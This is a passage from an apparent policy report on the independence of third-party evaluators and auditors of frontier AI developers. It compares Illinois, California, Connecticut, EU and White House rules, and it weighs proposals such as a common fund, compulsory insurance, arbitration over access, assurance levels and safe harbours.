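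There is no documented case of a government punishing or silencing an AI testing body in Britain, the EU or China. The closest European example concerns rules on online speech. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four campaigners from entering the United States, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor Americans. Officials who test American models could conceivably be barred in the same way.

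The lack of reported cases of coercion in China is weak evidence that its testers are free to report what they find. State-linked institutes do much of the testing there, so the government has little need to threaten testers it already directs. It also controls the press that would report a dispute.

### Attacks on private evaluators

Governments can also put pressure on evaluators they do not employ. In the United States, much of the criticism has focused on effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many of its supporters fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and some fund or work on AI safety. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then a Trump adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by the movement's billionaires.

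More officials joined in during September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The administration argued that this outlook would make the country fall behind China. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit concerns about AI before they lead to legislation. Officials may also have believed their argument about China.

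These officials attacked the movement in general, but others applied the charge to evaluators. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives saw the existing testing groups as too close to the leading companies, and that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. A few days later the Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), which compares AI safety experts to the online disinformation researchers it accuses of censorship. It calls METR "Anthropic's favored 'third-party evaluator'" and objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders.

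METR has replied that it takes no money from frontier developers. It names many of its donors on its website, including the UK AI Security Institute, and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. A small part of its income comes from advising the EU AI Office. METR therefore has financial ties to governments, though its funding is spread across several countries and many private donors.

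### Telling a fair question from a smear

A question about an evaluator is fair if it identifies a tie that could change the evaluator's findings. The evaluator can respond by disclosing the tie, taking the person concerned off the work or letting someone else do the assessment. None of these steps could answer the complaint about the chief executive's views on migration, which have no bearing on whether METR measured a model correctly. But the same article also objects that investors in AI companies support the organisations that assess them, which is a fair concern whatever the group's reasons for raising it.

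Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It has about 35 employees to examine Anthropic, which has thousands and can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also points out that the free tokens METR accepts are worth a lot of money.

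Gyges's argument about METR's donations is less convincing. METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Gyges also accuses Anthropic's chief executive of a "malicious lie" for comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, a much stronger charge than the evidence supports. But the essay sensibly proposes that METR have an accounting firm publicly review its conflicts of interest.

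Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 the group received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, which could dismiss a harsh report because its rival's employees support the group, while others could distrust a lenient report because OpenAI's own staff also contribute.

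Some companies have set their own criteria for independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. It announces that a METR team has begun receiving employee-like access, and names Accenture, Anthropic's business partner, as another evaluator. A company of Accenture's size can be financially independent of Anthropic and still have a stake in Anthropic's success. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. They would have the expertise, but also an interest in finding fault with a competitor.

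The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members are evaluators, wrote AEF-1, a standard for evaluator independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor of the tested company owns part of the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid the competitor to control it. The standard also allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", but gaps in the rules show only that a conflict could go unnoticed.

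Bak-Coleman's most difficult objection is that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. An evaluator can refuse donations and disclose friendships, but the developer still decides whether to invite it back.

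## What laws, standards and voluntary commitments now require

Evaluators would depend less on a developer's goodwill if the law required the developer to admit an evaluator. Illinois is the first American state to require this of frontier developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

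Two California laws from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to use one. Developers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Six American companies agreed in September 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
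|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the checker? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, whatever the result | No rule on fees, but some access must be free | No rule |
| What access does the developer owe? | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None | Released models, less restricted versions and their written reasoning | No rule |
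| Who controls publication? | The developer, which may redact on listed grounds | No right for the auditor to publish | The evaluator, usually after a delay of at most 30 working days | No rule; a board committee receives the findings |
| What forbids retaliation against the checker? | Nothing | Nothing | A conditional promise by the developer | Nothing |
| What protects the checker from lawsuits? | Nothing | Nothing | The same promise | Nothing |
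| Who can remove approval? | Nobody, as none is needed | A state agency | Nobody, as none is needed | Nobody, as none is needed |

All four let the developer choose who checks it. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.

### A compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Other parts of the act, such as the duty to report serious incidents to the state, take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

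The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework that covers a list of topics, and has followed it. The developer writes the framework, so a company with weak commitments could still pass. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which leaves room for a more thorough audit if the auditor wants one.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, since the act does not require developers to rotate auditors. The act also doesn't stop a developer from ending a contract before an unwelcome report arrives and hiring another auditor, although the developer would still owe an audit for that year.

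The act does not define "financial interest", so Anthropic could argue that it may hire Accenture, its business partner. No state body approves auditors in advance.

The act's rules on access are better. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and forbid copying, which is sensible. But the act does not name anyone to settle disagreements over what is reasonably necessary. The auditor must describe in its report the information it reviewed, so a careful reader may notice if something is missing.

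The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and any information whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The act does not let the auditor contest a redaction or publish its own version. Even the state's attorney general and emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted report, so they may be unable to tell whether a redaction was justified.

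Only the attorney general can enforce the audit requirement, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The maximum penalties equal 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer at the revenue threshold, and the leading developers earn far more. The act does not list refusing an auditor's request for documents as a finable violation. The attorney general could argue that an obstructed audit does not meet the act's requirement, but no court has ruled on this.

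Companies had some influence over the terms. The local news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* says legislators clarified auditors' qualifications, what audits cover and how secrets are protected after hearing concerns from Anthropic, a group called Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The audit requirement remained, and it is the main difference between the Illinois act and its models, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the California and New York laws.

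### Voluntary approval in California and Connecticut

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a system for approving independent verification organisations (IVOs). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The state's Government Operations Agency must develop its criteria by 1 January 2028, so there may be no approved IVOs until then. Before approving an organisation, the agency must consider its expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from control by the companies it assesses.

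The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its approval. The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of the IVO. A developer that disliked a report could complain on that last ground, and the law does not guarantee the IVO a hearing or an appeal. The agency could add both when it writes the procedures. Without them, an IVO might lose its approval for reasons almost as vague as the "lack of confidence" for which the OPCW's members dismissed José Bustani. SB 813 also lacks an equivalent of the clauses that stop regulators from interfering with the content of credit ratings.

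Lawmakers reduced the reward for passing an assessment. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have made courts presume a developer took reasonable care when someone sued over harm caused by its certified model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. Developers therefore have less reason to seek an assessment, but also to shop for a lenient one.

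AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report registered auditors for misconduct, and the agency can remove those that break the rules. The legislature's summary includes no similar way for auditors to report pressure from developers.

Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company they are auditing while the audit lasts. An earlier version of this rule would have barred them for another 12 months, but the current version lets them accept an offer the day after they finish. Cornaggia and colleagues found that rating analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved. The ban on negotiating during the audit will therefore help only if people obey it, and a private understanding between an auditor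 and a developer would be hard to detect.

On 2 June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a small pilot (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and a research institute must evaluate the scheme, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The limit leaves developers few IVOs to shop among, but it gives the department a lot of power over each one.

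Participation in the pilot is voluntary. Companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The paper also describes an Ohio bill that would let the state's attorney general license independent verification organizations and revoke a licence if an organization's independence was compromised. Kalkar and Chowdhury both work for Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company, so they have a stake in how governments shape this market.

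### Two proposals in Congress

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would require the largest frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act." It also proposes assessments twice a year, by IVOs that CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) would license, and would override some state AI laws.

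The draft would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. No enacted American audit law offers anything similar. Immunity can end a case before legal bills ruin a small evaluator. A developer could try to avoid the immunity by alleging wilful misconduct, so the protection would depend on how much evidence a judge required before letting such a claim proceed.

The exception is narrow, so the immunity could also protect careless work. Suppose an IVO skipped a test it had promised to run, and a flaw the test would have found harmed people. Those people would have to prove that the IVO acted wilfully, because negligence would not be enough. This is the trade-off in Dal Bó and colleagues' model of immunity, and limiting the immunity to findings made in good faith would reduce it.

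Immunity would not protect an IVO from losing its licence. Under the draft, the licence would come from a centre whose director the White House removed within a week in April 2026, and whose public reports officials later stopped. An administration that objected to an IVO's findings might find it easier to question the IVO's licence than to sue. Both proposals would therefore need clear limits on the licensing body's discretion and a way for IVOs to appeal to someone outside that body.

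### The European promise not to retaliate

The EU's Code of Practice applies to developers that sign it. In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta refused to sign.

Before releasing one of the most capable models, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test it, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as one already assessed. The second applies if the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. The signatory judges who is qualified, so it could use the second exception to avoid a critic, but it would then have to take the missing evidence into account when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable.

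After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released versions. It must also let some of them test versions with fewer safeguards and read the models' written reasoning, where these exist. The developer chooses these evaluators too, but must publish its selection criteria.

Signatories promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. This plainly covers lawsuits, and "technical" retaliation would presumably include closing an evaluator's account, as Midjourney did to Reid Southen. The promise applies only if the evaluator does not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use its findings to threaten anyone. The evaluator must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws,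 which cannot delay publication by more than 30 working days except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would make the danger materially worse.

This is the strongest protection for evaluators in any of the four texts, but it has gaps. It appears in the rules on testing after release, so it may not cover an evaluator that works inside a company on an unreleased model. A developer could also punish an evaluator by not choosing it again, which is neither a legal nor a technical step. The Code does not give evaluators a right to compensation either. An evaluator would have to complain to the European Commission, which could consider the breach when judging whether the developer had complied with the AI Act.

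### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the two-page Accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it describes four layers of protection. The company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The external auditor reports to that committee, which should make it harder for managers to suppress a finding.

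The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

In December the companies agreed to a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

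The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors are supposed to check. An auditor could use the month to prepare, but it could also end up helping to write the standards and then judging its own work. The timetable also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company that hires an auditor on 31 December could still have no report a year later.

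The Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, made this criticism in Fortune (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The gaps she describes are real, although Schellman sells AI assurance and some of the remedies she suggests, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation, would favour established companies like hers. In her example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a wider endorsement. The Accord would count that evaluation as an external assessment.

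### The conditions evaluators want

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on 18 September 2026, six days after Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Many other signatories run or work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from the terms they request. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions.

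- Independence: evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not pay them according to their findings.
- Range: each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Openness: evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. Redactions protect only listed interests, such as security and privacy, and the process has a time limit.
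- Protection from retaliation: companies do not punish evaluators for reasonable methods, for what they discover or for unflattering conclusions.
- Access: evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, and can talk to relevant staff one to one. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The first condition would probably rule out Accenture as an evaluator of Anthropic because the two companies are business partners. Neither the Illinois act nor the Accord clearly rules it out. The third and fifth conditions require more than OpenAI granted in November, when it barred Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models and limited which employees Apollo could speak with freely.

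The condition on retaliation calls for reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after an unwelcome finding. None of the laws addresses this funding beyond banning fees that depend on the result, and the letter does not specify where the money should come from. Donations already give METR some of this security, because OpenAI could not cut them off after a harsh report. Transluce is less secure in its current pilot, since OpenAI covers the computing costs. The letter also does not mention the most likely penalty, that the developer will not invite the evaluator back.

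The Forum's standard, AEF-1, is meant to turn such principles into terms on independence, access and transparency that an evaluator can adopt for a particular evaluation. The letter cites METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as early adopters. One of its examples is METR's pilot with four developers, but AEF-1 still left each company able to withdraw without the public learning of it. The standard is also voluntary, so a developer that rejects its terms risks only criticism.

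### Who is protected for speaking

A developer's employees have little protection when they talk to an evaluator. The Illinois act forbids developers to punish safety staff for disclosing a serious danger or a breach of the act, but only if they disclose it to the state's emergency management agency or attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not protect disclosures to outside auditors, even though the act requires developers to hire them.

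The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added a similar rule to the state's labour law. It also covers reports to officials and within the company, but not reports to outside evaluators. An employee in Tomek Korbak's position would therefore be safer taking a concern to the attorney general than to METR. If he told a superior first and METR afterwards, the law would protect only his report to the superior.

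These laws also cover only information about catastrophic dangers or legal breaches. An evaluator often needs more ordinary information, such as the name of a log file or the date a monitor failed. An employee who supplies it may not know whether it points to a breach. The Illinois act's enforcement section does not list retaliation among the violations it penalises, and the act gives individuals no new right to sue. A dismissed employee would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

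AB 1405 bars registered audit firms from retaliating against employees for whistleblowing, but it does not restrain the firms' clients. The protection could help someone like Brendan Whelan, who objected to his own organisation's report, or an auditor whose managers soften a finding to keep a client.

European law comes closer to protecting evaluators. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and their staff as well as employees, and it forbids retaliation, including cancelling a contract. An evaluator that found a breach and reported it to the authorities could have a legal claim if the developer ended its contract for doing so. But the directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, and it would not cover an unfavourable report that reveals no breach of the law.

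In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals, including contractors, from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. This would help an evaluator who went to a regulator but not one who published the same information. The Illinois and California audit laws do not stop a developer from suing its auditor over an accurate report or replacing the auditor the following year.

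## Proposed safeguards for AI verification, tested against known forms of pressure

Under the audit laws passed so far, a developer can replace an auditor whose report it dislikes. Researchers have proposed several ways to take that power away, and others to protect evaluators' access, reports and legal position. Most of these proposals address only one or two kinds of pressure, so their effect depends largely on how legislators combine them.

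### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale, into a common fund. A fund administrator would then choose and pay the independent verification organisation (IVO) for each assessment. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would have a role in governing the administrator.

Each IVO would bid with a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee would reject technically weak bids and compare prices only among the rest. A company could challenge the choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The IVO would earn its fee by completing agreed stages of work and would earn nothing extra for finding more failures, so it would have no financial reason to exaggerate them.

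Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. If a company disputed a finding on technical grounds, a panel that had no part in the original work would give a second opinion. This arrangement is modeled on the power of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to make a firm pay for an outside expert's review.

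Companies will dispute harsh reports but not lenient ones, so a panel that acted only on complaints from companies would miss errors in the companies' favor. Kalkar and colleagues partly solve this by having an oversight body also review a random sample of assessments. In Gujarat, random back-checks were part of a reform that made auditors more honest.

Supporters of a competitive market think reputation can provide much of this protection. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensed verifiers would build track records and so have an incentive to do excellent work, because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer with something to hide might be content with an incompetent verifier. The public needs verifiers with a reputation for finding problems, and that reputation could lose them business when developers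 do the hiring.

A fund also gives a lot of power to whoever controls its administrator. Kalkar and colleagues take as a model the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies and collects compulsory fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the board's budget and removed the board's chairman in 2021. A government that wanted gentler AI assessments could likewise replace the people who assign them. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms for the committee and a yearly public audit of the fund, but acknowledge that political conflicts of interest need more research.

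### Compulsory insurance

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes that insurers check developers. Each frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance. Insurers would have a financial reason to judge the risk accurately, since they would lose money on claims if they underestimated it and lose the client if they overestimated it. They could hire specialist evaluators, who would then answer to a company that loses money if their assessments are wrong. Fire insurers did something similar in 1894, when they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment.

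Unlike the common fund, insurance could also put pressure on developers to let evaluators in. If a developer needed cover to operate legally, an insurer could refuse to cover one that kept evaluators out.

However, insurers are moving away from AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client, and OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. CSIS says the worst problem is that insurers cannot see how clients use and control AI. It wants governments to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), partly to give insurers that information. Independent verification may therefore need to be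 in place before insurers can support it.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses. Trout (2025) examines that history in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and finds mixed results. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Terrorism insurers had a similar shock in September 2001. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought about, even with poor data, but fail badly when they haven't considered it.

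Even the successes are hard to interpret. Trout points out that nuclear insurance has been profitable, and that the specialist American insurer employs engineers who inspect the plants and influence the premiums. But an insurer that charges far too little for a very rare disaster will also make a profit every year until the disaster happens.

An insurer has less incentive to guard against the largest catastrophes because its policy limit caps what it pays. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its policy pays at most $2 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $2 million. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect such extreme risks and would keep public oversight for them.

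Others have proposed ways to spread these losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and can lose it if a defined disaster occurs. Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, partly so that they watch one another.

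### Whether developers could capture an insurer

Insurers also compete for clients, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) show in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* how this has weakened cyber insurance. Many insurers assess a company's security with a questionnaire because they fear a closer inspection would upset the client. They then set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security may save nothing.

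After an attack, the lawyers that insurers supply sometimes do not want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because the record could help someone sue. This is a serious problem for a scheme meant to produce public reports. An AI insurer would want to know the truth about its client, but the two would usually be on the same side in court, and a damaging report would cost them both money. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Without a duty to disclose, insurers could make accurate findings under a compulsory insurance scheme and keep them private.

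Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a narrower scheme. A few frontier developers would have to buy at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes from an insurer rated highly for financial strength. No developer could use an insurer that it alone owned, as Google and Microsoft might otherwise do. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that private companies would not willingly offer much more than $500 million, so the developers would probably have to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together.

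The companies being checked would then own their checker. Trout argues that mutuals have a good record, because each member pays for the others' carelessness and so has reason to police them. But the members would also share an interest in low standards, because courts often judge negligence against normal industry practice. Trout concedes that an insurer with a monopoly might resist research that would raise the standard. Stricter liability would reduce this problem, but a developer-owned mutual would still need someone outside the industry to check its assessments.

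### When a developer refuses access

Kalkar and colleagues would settle disputes over access through an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides. Before testing began, the IVO would record what evidence it needed and why. A company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, such as different data that could be used to answer the same question. If the company and the IVO could not agree, the arbitrator would decide whether the alternative was good enough.

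Delay could defeat this procedure. Kalkar and colleagues note that the leading companies release a new model about every two months, so a slow ruling might come after customers have stopped using the model in question. Charnock and colleagues propose a helpful default for embedded assessments, in which the evaluator gets what it asks for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

The default would be stronger if refusal stopped the developer's work. Charnock and colleagues cite American meat plants, where no one may slaughter an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is present. An AI law could similarly forbid a developer from releasing a model while defying an arbitrator. That would give evaluators a lot of power, so the arbitrator would need to act within days and reject requests with little relevance to the assessment.

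When evidence is still missing, Kalkar and colleagues would let an IVO report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. They describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for data and failed to give state auditors complete and timely records. A finding of "insufficient evidence" is useful only if it has consequences, because a developer that expects to fail would much prefer it to a documented flaw. Government buyers and insurers could treat the finding as a failure to pass until the developer supplies the missing evidence.

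### Reports, redactions and escalation

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not a finding just because it disliked it. The evaluator would keep control of the text and state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The developer would publish a separate response listing the recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and its reasons for rejecting the rest.

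A fixed schedule gives some protection against quiet pressure, because readers will notice if a report fails to appear. Kalkar and colleagues would tell the public less. The full report would go to the company, the oversight body and, if the company had to correct something, a regulator or court. Bodies settling a dispute would see the parts relevant to it, and companies that use the model would get findings about their own use. Policymakers, standards bodies and the public would get anonymous results combined from many assessments. The public would also get a structured statement of each assessment's scope, result and limitations. This protects secrets better but makes the public more dependent on the oversight body. It would be safer to combine the two approaches by publishing the evidence wherever it reveals no legitimate secret.

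Serious findings also need to reach someone who can act. In METR's March 2026 pilot, Anthropic fixed a monitoring bug in less than 24 hours, although METR's public report describes no formal procedure for escalating a concern. A company might hesitate, however, if a fix would delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee formally accountable for responding to findings. An evaluator could take an unresolved problem to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body.

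Developers could be less willing to host evaluators voluntarily if the evaluators might report to the government or publish detailed findings. Some might accept an assessment only if they could block its publication. A private assessment may still lead developers to fix dangerous flaws, so it is better than none, but nobody should present it as public verification.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. For the most advanced developers, they recommend a near-term goal of AAL-2, which requires more non-public information, less trust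 in the company's statements and a broader look at the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

The levels could discourage developers from obstructing audits. If a developer cut off access halfway through an AAL-2 audit, the auditor could issue only a lower level, and customers would see the change without reading the report closely. Customers might mistake AAL-1 for a safety certificate, so the label should appear beside a list of what the auditor did not check. Brundage and colleagues also want a conclusion to lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer hold, so that a company could not keep advertising an old result after changing its model.

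### Lawsuits and secrecy agreements

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from legal action if they follow certain rules. Charnock and colleagues propose including one in each assessment agreement, so that the developer could not sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope or over findings reported through the agreed process. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers as well as developers to create safe harbours. A law could protect evaluators whom no developer has invited, such as Reid Southen, the artist who tested Midjourney.

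A broad safe harbour could protect careless work, as could the immunity proposed in Congress. Brundage and colleagues would therefore limit the safe harbour to auditors who follow established good practice, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability. But a hostile developer could dispute each condition in court, for example by claiming that the evaluator exceeded the agreed scope.

Evaluators therefore also need help with legal costs. Kalkar and colleagues' proposed budget for the common fund has no account for this. A legislature could add one to pay for an evaluator's defence as the case proceeds, with the evaluator repaying the money if a court finds they were dishonest. It could also require a developer that brings a baseless claim to pay both sides' costs, as many American states already do for some lawsuits meant to silence critics.

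Confidentiality agreements need limits as well. Charnock and colleagues would preserve evaluators' right to report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities. An SEC rule sets a useful precedent by forbidding anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. A similar rule for AI could cover employees who answer an evaluator's questions. It should protect disclosures to evaluators and officials but not to the public, because developers would reasonably object to an exception that let people publish their secrets.

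### Protection from governments

Most of these proposals assume that the government supports the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues briefly suggest insulating the oversight body from political shifts and funding restrictions, possibly by setting it up outside government. The dismissals and silences at the American testing centre and the chemical weapons inspectorate suggest what such insulation would require.

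The first protection is a fixed term for the head of the verification body, with dismissal only for misconduct and after a hearing. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a strong form of this protection. The term is 15 years, and only Congress, not the president, can remove the head from office. A testing centre within the executive branch might not be able to have the same protection, because the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to protect such officials. Congress could instead have the Accountability Office check whether the centre suppressed findings.

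A budget approved for several years would make it harder to punish the centre for one report by cutting its funding. A later legislature could still repeal the budget, but would have to do so openly. A statutory duty to publish would help the centre resist informal orders to stay silent. The duty would need an exception for details that would help an attacker, but the centre would have to state that it had withheld something and show the withheld details to a legislative committee.

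An evaluator could also file each report with partner institutes in several countries, so that no single government could suppress every copy. This might break secrecy laws, and every extra copy could leak. Depositing only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text, would be safer. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone who later obtains the report can use it to check whether somebody altered the text. It would not help if nobody ever released the report.

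### An international inspectorate

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, with power to inspect systems and require audits. The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country enforced agreed standards on its developers, and members could restrict trade in AI products with countries that didn't. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

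An international body could report on a developer whose government was protecting it, but it would need that government's permission to enter. Iran has shown how much a state can withhold from the IAEA. The certification proposal has the advantage of trade penalties, which would make refusal more expensive. But they would work poorly against the United States or China, whose models and chips other countries want. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Without American consent, inspectors could not enter the sites of most leading developers.

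If governments do create an inspectorate, it should employ its own staff and have a secure income, as UNMOVIC did in Iraq. It should also be able to start an inspection on its own evidence. A smaller group of willing countries could begin by recognising one another's evaluations and sharing evaluators, although that would not give them access to developers outside the group.

### One invented case

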